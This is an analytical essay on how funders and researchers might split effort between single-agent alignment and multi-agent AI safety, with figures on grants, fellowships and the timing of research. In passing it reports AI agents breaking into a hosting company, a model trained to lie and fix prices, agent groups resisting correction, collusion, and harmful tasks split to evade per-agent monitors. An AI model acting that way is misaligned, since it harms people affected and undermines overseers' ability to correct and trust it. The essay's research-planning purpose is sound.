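Coefficient Giving spreads its money much more widely. In 2024 it directed $87 million to charities working on problems such as malaria and childhood vaccination, according to its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, and it backed work on the dangers of creating mirror bacteria. This protects it if AI matters less than it expects, but doesn't hedge between unipolar and multipolar futures.

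In 2025, Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 areas of AI safety research. Its grantees include Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts Redwood's grant at $36 million, more than three times the joint call's budget. Outside investigation of a developer's agents is useful whether there is one powerful developer or several, so a generalist funder can do a lot for multipolar futures without a multi-agent programme.

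Macroscopic Ventures funds a broader range of work than its role in cooperative AI suggests. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's entire income in 2024 was roughly $3 million, about a tenth as much. Macroscopic says it can deploy up to $100 million a year, including investments, across AI, long-term risks to society and animal welfare, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

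Two of Macroscopic's priorities come close to a hedge between futures with one powerful AI and futures with many, although Macroscopic doesn't describe them that way. One is conflict, including conflict that cooperative AI might prevent, and it matters most when several powers can fight. The other is the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, which can happen in any future but is probably worst if one of them gains control of a dominant system. A funder who chooses priorities by type of harm may therefore cover both futures without estimating the odds of either.

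The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term future, had three tracks in its 2025 funding round and added together what each recommended for an organisation, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. This gives it some of the variety of judgement that several small funders would have, but the tracks don't correspond to unipolar and multipolar futures.

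### One broad funder or several specialists?

Suppose all the funders together have $100 million a year, and the best split is 75/25 in favour of unipolar work, as in the earlier example. A single generalist with all the money could choose that split. But if one specialist has $85 million for unipolar work and another has $15 million for multipolar work, the split is 85/15. Neither specialist has made a mistake, because the split depends on how rich their donors are.

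With logarithmic returns, the 85/15 split in this case does little harm, about as much as losing 3% of the money. Specialists could easily make up for that if they chose better projects than a generalist would. That is plausible in a subject where reviewers need to know both game theory and machine learning. An unplanned portfolio is a serious problem only if it is far from the best split or misses important projects on one side.

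A generalist can also correct the split. If specialists have $55 million for unipolar work and $15 million for multipolar work, a generalist with the remaining $30 million should give $20 million to the first and $10 million to the second. That brings the total back to 75/25.

If the multipolar specialist raises another $1 million, a generalist that keeps total funding at 75% unipolar and 25% multipolar will move $750,000 of its own money from multipolar to unipolar work. The specialist's donor has then added only $250,000 to multipolar work, and has in effect paid for unipolar research with the rest. If the generalist ignores what other funders do, multipolar work gains the full $1 million. A specialist can't tell which is happening unless the generalist publishes a target, or at least explains how it reacts to other funders.

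Relying on one broad funder is risky because its staff may misjudge how much single-agent alignment research carries over to a multipolar future, and that mistake would affect the whole budget. Several funders are less likely to all make the same mistake, provided their views are independent.

### A field with few donors

Polaris Ventures provided 99% of the Cooperative AI Foundation's income in 2023, as part of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*, 2023). If Polaris withdrew its support, the field's main specialist organization could lose most of its income, although its reserves would give it time to find another donor.

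The foundation seems to be aware of this. Its 2026 advertisement for its first chief executive listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Chief Executive Officer*, 2026). *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that Brigit Goebelbecker was due to start as chief executive in October, after two years working on strategy at the AI Security Institute.

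Having more donors helps less if their wealth rises and falls together. Macroscopic invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic filed to do so in October 2026. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' value.

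The sums could still transform a field this small. One dollar in every 4,000 of Berger's $40 billion would pay for another $10 million funding call on multi-agent safety every year. A fall in AI share prices could then cut the budgets of both specialists and generalists at once. If prices fell because AI had stopped improving, there might be less need for the research. If they fell because of a price war between equally capable developers, a multipolar future would look more likely just as the money to study it ran out.

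Funders can reduce this dependence by changing how they give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now offers some of its money as matching pledges, which pay out only as other people donate. For example, a pledge of $100,000 at a one-to-one rate pays in full once the recipient has raised $100,000 elsewhere. One aim is to diversify organisations' funding. But a good project with no other supporters may get nothing, and multi-agent safety has fewer potential supporters than better-known subjects.

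A small field also has few independent judges. About a third of the money in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 17 grants went to projects led by people it lists as advisers or affiliates, including Conitzer. Some of them probably took on these roles after receiving their grants, and the foundation relies on outside reviewers when its advisers or affiliates apply. Some overlap is hard to avoid, but it raises the chance that everyone will overlook the same idea.

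### Gaps between mandates

The three proposals in the opening example would have very different chances of funding. The team that wants to detect hidden intentions could apply to most generalist funders. The team working on promises between rival governments' agents could try the Cooperative AI Foundation or ARIA. The project on copies that all make the same mistake would have more trouble finding a funder, because the foundation gives low priority to agents with a shared goal and the joint call is for agents that different actors deploy. A company might pay for the project, but only to the extent that such mistakes cost it money.

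Funders also leave a gap between technical and political work, for example on checking whether rival governments keep their promises about AI development. The foundation's research grants are for "AI for cooperation", which doesn't necessarily include helping people cooperate to build AI. The joint call excludes work that promotes particular policies or laws. Neither rule forbids technical research on verification, but a team that wants to design a treaty and also persuade governments to sign it may need several funders. Macroscopic has funded both legal research and cooperative AI, so existing donors may be able to close this gap.

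Some projects may be too expensive for most specialist funders. The $3 million test environment in the earlier example would cost three times the joint call's maximum for a project. The Cooperative AI Foundation has no fixed upper limit, but none of its grants had exceeded £385,000 when it published its 2025 guidelines. Of the multi-agent programmes described here, only ARIA's clearly has enough money for a project that size, and it is already building its Arena. If the Arena proves poorly suited to studying conflict between states, no other specialist funder could easily afford an alternative.

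### When the funder also builds AI

AI developers pay for a substantial part of this research. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about a fifth, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Google DeepMind and Google.org, which are both involved in the joint call, belong to a company that will sell agents.

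Developers also help to run the specialist charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. Three of its five trustees on the charity register work for Google DeepMind or Macroscopic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a trustee until 1 March 2025, according to the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). The partners in the joint call are therefore less independent of one another than their names suggest.

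Funding from AI developers has advantages. Developers know what their next agents will be able to do, and they are more likely to use a method in their products if they helped pay for it. Google DeepMind also argues that no single lab can solve multi-agent safety, and that safety standards need support from a diverse group of independent researchers. There is no public sign that any developer has used these grants to block an unwelcome finding.

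Applicants may also avoid subjects that are awkward for a funder, even if nobody tells them to. A researcher who hopes for Google's money might study fraud among shopping agents rather than whether it is dangerous for one company to run most of the world's agents. This conflict of interest is worse than usual in research on polarity, because a leading developer is one of the few organisations that could become the dominant power in a unipolar future. It has much more interest in research that makes other people's agents safer to deal with than in research on how rivals could resist its own agents.

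The joint call offers some protection because Schmidt Sciences manages the applications and each partner can fund projects separately. ARIA or Schmidt Sciences could therefore pay for a proposal that Google found uncomfortable. It should be easier to judge how well this works once the awards are public, particularly if the partners disclose who paid for each project.

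## Who can do multi-agent safety research, and how should people divide the work?

Many of the people best suited to multi-agent safety research have never worked on AI safety. The earlier calculations treated researchers as interchangeable, assuming that anyone who joined the multipolar side could have worked on the unipolar side instead. That is roughly true of a machine learning graduate, but mostly false of a professor who has spent thirty years on bargaining theory. The best division of work therefore depends on who is available.

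### What each group knows

Game theorists and economists know most about deals between parties with different aims. Some specialise in mechanism design, choosing rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. The UK AI Security Institute is funding Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues to apply this to AI. Part of their project is about memory, because a developer can decide what an AI remembers, which no employer can do with staff. Most economists know much less about how real AI models behave. For example, a theory of rational players wouldn't predict that some agents in Anthropic's tests kept trusting a source that other sources contradicted.

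Multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers know from experience how unstable groups of learning agents can become. Their methods often assume perfectly rational, adversarial opponents. Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued at a summer school in August 2026 that the field has to move beyond this assumption, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). He wants systems that can work out who they are dealing with, how those others think and how the others' behaviour is changing.

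Security researchers are good at imagining what an attacker would do, but they may have less experience with agents that are partly rivals and partly partners. They are also hard to recruit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of publications about hiring in the field, notes that nearly half the AI lab jobs on one careers website required security skills, and that very few programmes train people for this work.

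Staff at AI companies know how their companies' models were trained, which can be essential for explaining what a group of agents did. OpenAI believes that training models to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, but outsiders can't confirm this. Company staff know much less about their rivals' agents, and they may not be free to publish what they find.

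Alignment researchers already know how to test models for deception and examine their internals, though many would have to learn game theory. Aashiq Muhamed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, for example, combines the two by using interpretability to look for the internal mechanisms that make models collude. Some people have moved from game theory to alignment research. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped introduce safe Pareto improvements, now works at Redwood Research, which is best known for research on controlling misaligned models.

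### Training routes

The Cooperative AI Foundation runs or supports most of the specialist training. The table compares its two fellowships with MATS, a large fellowship programme that covers all of AI safety.

| Programme | Places | Applicants | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | 14 | 240 | 6% |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town, 2026 | 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
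| MATS, summer 2026 | About 120 | About 2,200 | 5% |

Applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship rose by 35% in a year, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. That is consistent with the 177 applications reported in *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Tilli instead gives 150 for the first year, which would make the rise 60%.

Most of the fourteen fellows were already doing doctorates, so the fellowship added fewer than fourteen new researchers. It pays for things like conferences and computing. Only fellows who ranked in the top 1% of applicants, presumably two or three people, also get up to $40,000 a year for living expenses. The fellowship therefore mostly influences what students work on and whom they meet.

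The Cape Town fellowship lasted three months and ended in April 2026. Its fellows came from eight countries, and their mentors included Conitzer and researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Ten fellows working for three months do two and a half years of full-time work in total, so most of the fellowship's value depends on what they do next.

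Shorter programmes reach more people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's five-day summer school had 45 participants in 2026, down from more than 65 the year before. Its *Introduction to Cooperative AI* describes an eight-week course that requires little prior knowledge and has included an economics student, a software engineer and a journalist. PIBBSS, an organisation that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, is running a fellowship in Cape Town until February 2027 for researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy.

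All of this is small compared with general AI safety training. *Talent Constraints* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026. The 24 fellows in the two specialist programmes would be about 1% of that total, although some fellows in general programmes also study groups of agents.

### Are applicants, mentors or money scarce?

Low acceptance rates make places look scarcer than they are, because people often apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people apply to the same five programmes, and each programme takes a different 40 people, each has an acceptance rate of 4%, but 20% of the applicants get a place.

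*Talent Constraints* reports that many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. Good applicants may be scarce, or programmes may have trouble recognising them. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. Information in the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The comparison covers only people who got in, but it suggests that programmes turn away many applicants who would have done well.

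A lack of money limited the size of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town. Before it began, the fellowship had more than 1,000 applicants and enough mentors, but could pay for only six fellows, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025). Each fellow cost about $20,500, and there was room for nine more. The programme ended up with ten, although the UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) had advertised twelve places. Filling the remaining five of the 15 places would have cost roughly $100,000, which is very little for a field whose main specialist funder had more than £2 million in reserve.

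With a much larger grant, the programme would have run short of mentors. Another $1 million could have paid for about 48 more fellows, but the eight mentors named by the foundation would then have had about seven fellows each, instead of one or two.

A shortage of experienced supervisors also seems to be the main constraint in AI safety generally. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that a lack of senior people limited growth even at organisations with funding. Those organisations mostly hired people who needed little supervision, which made it harder for beginners to gain experience.

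Willing mentors may be less scarce than this suggests. MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Many of those it rejected may have been unsuitable, or MATS may have lacked room for them. A funder interested in multi-agent safety could ask MATS how many of the rejected applicants had proposed multi-agent projects.

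On this evidence, multi-agent safety has plenty of junior applicants, is occasionally short of small sums, and usually lacks experienced supervisors. Funding a year off teaching for an established game theorist might therefore do more good than funding several more beginners.

### Comparative advantage

People should usually do the work in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning the work for which they give up the least other useful work. This can differ from the work they do better than other people. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, could produce the following numbers of useful results in a year if they worked on only one kind of problem.

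| | Single-agent alignment | Multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 |

Ana is better than Ben at both kinds of research. If each of them spends half the year on each problem, together they produce 3.5 results of each kind. If Ben works only on multi-agent safety and Ana spends a quarter of her time on it, they produce 4.5 single-agent results and 4 multi-agent ones. They produce more of both because Ana gives up 1.5 single-agent results for each multi-agent result, while Ben gives up only a third of one.

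If the two kinds of result are equally valuable, Ana should work only on single-agent alignment. With Ben on multi-agent safety, they produce 9 results in total, compared with 7 if both divide their time evenly and 5 if they swap fields. Ana should switch to multi-agent safety only if a result there is worth more than 1.5 single-agent results.

That could well be true if multi-agent safety is very short of people. In the earlier example, with 550 people on the unipolar side and 50 on the multipolar side, the best plan was for 100 people to switch. This assumed that they would be as good at multipolar work as the existing specialists. If they were only two-thirds as good, about 80 should switch, and if they were half as good, about 60. If they were less than about 27% as good, nobody should. (These figures assume that none of the unipolar work carries over to a multipolar future.)

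So switching can be worthwhile even for alignment researchers who aren't as good as the specialists, but people like Ben should switch first. Real researchers don't have a table of outputs like Ana and Ben's, but they could try a three-month project on each side and ask people who know both fields to compare the results.

### When funding one side costs the other nothing

If an economist could never have worked on interpretability, funding her to work on multi-agent safety takes no researcher away from single-agent alignment. If multi-agent safety grows from 50 people to 64, the headcount doesn't show whether alignment lost 14 people or none.

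The 14 PhD fellows for 2026 offer a rough test. In their biographies, five mention work at MATS or on alignment, such as interpretability or monitoring a model's reasoning. The other nine mostly describe work in areas like statistics, cognitive science, algorithmic game theory and multi-agent learning. One of the nine, Alistair Letcher, considers aligning AI with humanity less urgent than aligning the owners of AI with everyone else, so he might not have wanted to join a single-agent project.

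Suppose all 14 join the multipolar side in the earlier example. If they would all otherwise have worked on the unipolar side, the loss there cancels about 31% of the gain. If only five would have, the loss cancels about 11%.

Researchers' differing abilities matter most to people who think single-agent alignment covers much of the work needed in a multipolar future. If half of it carries over, the next multipolar researcher is worth only 0.44 times as much as the next unipolar one, and under the earlier formula nobody should specialize in multipolar work. But that assumes everyone could do either job. An economist who can contribute only to multi-agent safety should still do so, because that work has some value and they couldn't do the unipolar work instead.

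One problem with this argument is that the economist's salary could have paid for somebody else. If a good interpretability researcher is waiting for a job, funding the economist means less work gets done on single-agent alignment. If alignment groups can't take on more people because they lack supervisors, the loss is much smaller.

The other problem is that specialists can be more flexible than their job titles suggest. Bergemann and Morris are economists, but their grant is for aligning and controlling AI, including how a single system adapts to its user. Some of the statisticians and computer scientists among the fellows could probably retrain too. The argument is stronger for people like Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University who leads a working group at a centre for nuclear disarmament. The Cooperative AI Foundation is funding her to study AI systems' coercive abilities,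 and she seems unlikely to switch to reverse-engineering neural networks.

### Companies and universities

Universities can afford more multi-agent experiments than people might expect. The largest of Anthropic's searches for security holes used 27 million tokens. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), generating that many tokens would cost about $1,080, plus $8 for every million tokens the agents read. Repeating the experiment 100 times would cost more than $100,000, which is a lot for a doctoral student but which a research grant could cover.

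Researchers outside AI companies probably can't run the largest experiments. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If new problems appear only in groups of that size, companies will see them first.

Even a rich university can't buy access to the training process. Only a developer can retrain its best model with and without a particular kind of teamwork and compare the results. The engineers who build a safety method into a product also have to check that it doesn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research reports that nobody outside the leading companies can study this.

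Outsiders also have trouble finding out how agents behave once customers use them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) says that standard monitoring software is making it easier for companies to share records of this behavior with researchers. But companies worry about legal liability, so sharing them will probably require laws that protect the companies. Without such protection, researchers would depend on partnerships with the companies.

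A sensible division of work might look like this:

| Work | Who is best placed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how leading models learn to work in groups | Companies | They control the training |
| Studying groups of agents in everyday use | Companies, or outsiders with access to their records | They hold the data |
| Testing different companies' agents together | Universities and government institutes | They can buy access to all the models and don't sell any of them |
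| Looking for signs of collusion inside models | Both | Universities can examine downloadable models, and companies their own |
| Theory of bargaining and commitment | Universities | It needs little computing power |
| Agreements between rival states | Universities and peace research institutes | Companies have little commercial reason to do it |

Theory can still be very relevant to companies. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can resist correction even if each member would accept it. A company that tests agents only individually could miss this. In August 2026, according to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in developers' reports on new models were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the report on Anthropic's Opus 5.

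University incentives suit some of this work well. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability was a good fit for academics because it leads to publishable papers and doesn't need the largest models. The same is true of much game theory. Building and maintaining a shared test environment is less likely to lead to a professorship, so funders may have to hire engineers directly.

### One research community or two?

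Multi-agent and single-agent researchers have good reason to stay in close contact. A monitor that checks each agent separately can miss a harmful task split among several agents so that each piece looks harmless. People who build monitors may spend years improving a method with this flaw if they never talk to people who study groups of agents.

Separation would also make hiring harder. MATS Research found that safety organisations rely heavily on trusted recommendations and on having worked with a candidate before. An excellent game theorist whom nobody in AI safety has met would be at a serious disadvantage.

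However, a single community might choose people who resemble its existing members. Across three MATS cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This may be partly because most of those admitted had good scores. Still, a general programme that relies on such a test could reject an excellent economist for a weakness that hardly affects her research.

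Specialist programmes can look for different skills. David Norman, then managing director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, says in the foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) that the field needs strong computer scientists who know game theory, as well as social scientists, experts on complex systems and people who apply theory in practice. Supervisors who know the subject can also keep a student from spending a year on a problem that was solved in the 1980s.

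It therefore seems best to keep specialist programmes and research groups but have them share people. The Cooperative AI Foundation already does some of this by partnering with MATS and PIBBSS to support early-career researchers. Joint supervision would be another easy way to share expertise. A student working on detecting collusion could have one supervisor who understands why agents would collude and another who knows how to find evidence of it inside a model.

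## Should multi-agent work be done now or left until later?

The best split of researchers can change over time. A funder who thinks a quarter of the field should work on multipolar problems could hire specialists for them now, or put everyone on single-AI problems for two years and then add the specialists. By then she would know more, and AI might do much of the research. But waiting could go badly if the specialists take years to train.

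### Which work gains from an early start?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Ord gave one main reason to delay, which he called nearsightedness. People can't see a distant danger clearly, so they may study the wrong problem or spend years on something that later tools would make easy. This has happened in multi-agent safety, where the 2024 simulation results are already out of date.

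Some work is more valuable when done early. Changing a field's direction helps more before the field has gone far the wrong way. People trained early have longer to use their training and can recruit others. Some research has to happen in stages, so adding staff at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent growing the field or setting its direction could be worth ten times as much as usual. But he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If powerful AI is only a few years away, both of these factors of ten should be much smaller, because the danger is easier to see and new recruits have less time to contribute.

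Training people can still be worthwhile. Suppose a supervisor gives up a year of research to train two newcomers who would otherwise have left the field. Together they make up for the lost year in six months if each becomes as productive as she is, or in two years if each is only a quarter as productive.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to do specific research early as well. If AI arrives late, many people will have had time to prepare, but if it arrives soon, only those working now can help. Because returns diminish, an extra year of work does more good where the total is small. In his simpler model, the value of work aimed at an early arrival (*S*), relative to work aimed at a late one (*L*), is

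[*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)],

where *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total effort it will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Work aimed at an early arrival therefore came out about three times as valuable, although the colleagues thought an early arrival much less likely.

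In a second model, where work done today mainly attracts more work later, the late case came out ahead by about half. The colleagues' estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, a range wide enough to reverse the first result. Cotton-Barratt's firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work was hugely better than the other.

The same reasoning applies to multipolar research. Suppose there is a 20% chance that powerful rival AIs will start dealing with one another in two years and an 80% chance that they will start in ten. If the field starts with 50 people and grows by 20% a year, it will do 110 person-years of work in the first case and about 1,300 in the second. Work aimed at the early case is then about three times as valuable, provided two years is long enough to achieve anything.

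### Will the picture be clearer soon?

Waiting for polarity to become clear works only if it becomes clear in time to act. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, partly because shortages of computing power could still slow progress. Automated research might therefore arrive without making it clear whether one developer will get far ahead of the others. If an explosion does follow, polarity could become obvious only a few months before it is too late to act.

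Another argument for waiting is that the first disaster may involve one company's system, long before rival AIs have anything to bargain over. If so, research on bargaining between AIs would never be used. This is a good reason to do a lot of single-system work, but a problem that arrives later may still need to be started on sooner if it takes longer to solve. Suppose a single-system problem will arrive in three years and take one year to solve, while a multipolar problem will arrive in five years and take four. Work on the multipolar problem would have to start within a year, while work on the single-system problem could wait for two.

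### What is it worth to learn the answer?

Suppose the funder with $10 million can pay for 40 researcher-years over the next four years. She will learn after two years whether the future is unipolar or multipolar, and research done after the fourth year will be too late.

As in the earlier example, a unipolar future has a 60% chance, and 550 people work on the unipolar side and 50 on the multipolar side. If a year of unipolar research is worth 1 unit in a unipolar future, a year of multipolar research is worth 5.5 units in a multipolar future, because so few people do it. Each kind of work is worth nothing in the other future.

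She could employ ten people on multipolar work throughout, or start them there and move them if the future turns out to be unipolar. She could also save all the money for two years and then hire 20 people for the right side. A fourth plan is to employ two multipolar specialists now and save the rest of the money. The table shows the expected number of units from each plan.

| Plan | New staff are useful at once | New staff need a year to learn |
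|---|---|---|
| Start multipolar work and never change | 88 | 66 |
| Start multipolar work and change if necessary | 100 | 72 |
| Wait, then hire for the right side | 112 | 56 |
| Keep two specialists and save the rest | 110 | 77 |

Waiting is a funder's best plan if she can hire people who are useful immediately, and her worst if new hires need a year to learn. If she starts now, learning whether the future will have one powerful AI or many adds 12 units if her staff can switch research areas immediately, 6 if they need a year to retrain, and nothing if they need two.

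Keeping two specialists does well in both columns. The figure of 77 units depends on them halving the time it takes to train new colleagues in multipolar work. If they can't, the plan produces only 59 units, so the first people hired should be able to teach.

The table also assumes that early research is as useful as later research. If nearsightedness halves the value of the first two years' work and staff need a year to learn, starting with ten people and changing if necessary produces about 61 units, only slightly more than waiting. The plan with two specialists still produces about 75.

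Less reliable information is worth little. Suppose that after two years the funder gets only a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whichever future is coming. Even if staff can move at once, this adds less than 1 unit instead of 12. If the forecast is "unipolar", there is still a 14% chance of a multipolar future, and multipolar work is so short of people that moving them away from it barely helps. Delaying much for a slightly better forecast would be a mistake.

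### Could AI do the research later?

AI is quickly getting better at research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that pace continued for two years, the horizon would be longer than a working year.

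The trend seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew up a list of tasks from its internal records and had Claude models judge how much of each task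 Claude did, though people might have judged differently.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also points to rapid change. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR looked at the company's internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

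OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and expects such a system to be able to do alignment research too.

Agents are less impressive at everyday research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, for tasks agents complete 80% of the time, METR-based projections imply lengths 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI.

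For safety research, the most relevant evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain models that deceived people, flattered them or gave in to attempts to get round their safeguards. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The researchers had to propose an idea in one shot, so the study didn't compare two full research projects. Still, the result suggests that a funder can leave some work to AI if there is a clear test of success.

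Leaving such work until later might allow far more of it to get done. If AI made 50 researchers ten times as productive for only three months, they would do 125 person-years of work, more than the same people would do in two ordinary years. The funder would need to save money for computing power instead of salaries. But AI can't speed up everything tenfold, because rival governments would still have to negotiate over inspections and companies would still have to agree on standards for their agents.

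### Can AI decide what to study?

Even if AI can do the research, someone still has to decide which research to do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise. These tasks have no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors when judging the results. A funder who asked an AI how to split her budget would have trouble telling good advice from bad.

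AI might make the problem worse. If developers train a model to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of a model also share blind spots, so ten copies might all advise against multipolar research because they all overestimate how much single-agent alignment carries over to a multipolar world. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent researchers.

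People make bad choices too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in an invisible substance that carried light. Experiments eventually corrected them, but someone who neglects multipolar research might discover the mistake only when rival AIs are already in conflict.

Tests suggest that AI's research judgement is still weak but improving. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities.

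For now, funders should probably use AI to find arguments they have missed, but make the decision themselves. They could also ask models from different developers, though models trained in similar ways may still make the same mistakes. People who can judge multi-agent research will remain valuable even if AI does most of it, which is another reason to start training them now.

### What is hard to change later?

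Protocols that many companies share are hard to replace, because each company has little reason to switch before the others do. Engineers published a new internet addressing system, IPv6, in the 1990s, and much of the internet still used the old one 25 years later. If companies adopt a protocol for identifying AI agents that can't show who is responsible for each agent, adding that feature later could be just as slow.

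Researchers should concentrate now on features that would be especially hard to add later, such as a way to revoke an agent's permissions. They don't need to settle every detail yet. A standard designed for today's agents might suit later ones badly, which is the nearsightedness Ord describes, so early protocols should be easy to update.

Early training choices also affect how agents treat one another. A developer can sometimes correct such a choice, as Anthropic did when it dropped the business training that had made Claude lie and fix prices, but only after someone notices the behaviour. It may be impossible to correct once an agent has made a binding threat or a company has given it control of something important.

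Work on these choices, on shared protocols and on training supervisors should therefore start now. Research on how rival states could check each other's AI should also start now, because diplomats will need time to use the results. Proofs about bargaining can partly wait for better AI, since computers can check them, although people still have to decide which assumptions are realistic. Detailed simulations of a future AI economy can mostly wait until the simulated agents are closer to the real ones.

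### Signs that should change the split

Funders can decide in advance what evidence would make them move money.

| Sign | Favours multipolar work | Favours unipolar work | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between leading developers | Followers keep catching up | One developer's lead grows over several releases | The best models may be unreleased |
| Access to models | Many countries can run models close to the best | A company or government keeps a much better model to itself | A developer may hold a model back only until it is safe |
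| Agreements between states | Rivals accept limits that each has to check | Several states merge their AI projects under one authority | Leaders may announce agreements that nobody can enforce |
| Agent traffic between companies | More agents deal with other companies' agents | Most agents deal only with others from the same company | One company may supply the agents on both sides |

Because the same lag matters more when AI improves faster, a gap that stays constant in months could hide a growing difference in capability.

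How often different companies' agents interact is a better guide to which multi-agent problems are urgent than to who will hold power. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for this, but developers could provide one. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026. Anthropic could also count how many of those decisions involved another company's agent.

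Suppose a funder who gives a unipolar future a 60% chance sees a sign that is three times as likely in a unipolar future as in a multipolar one. The odds of a unipolar future rise from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, or about 82%. If doubling multipolar work is worth half as much as doubling unipolar work, the formula for the best split cuts the multipolar share from 25% to 10%.

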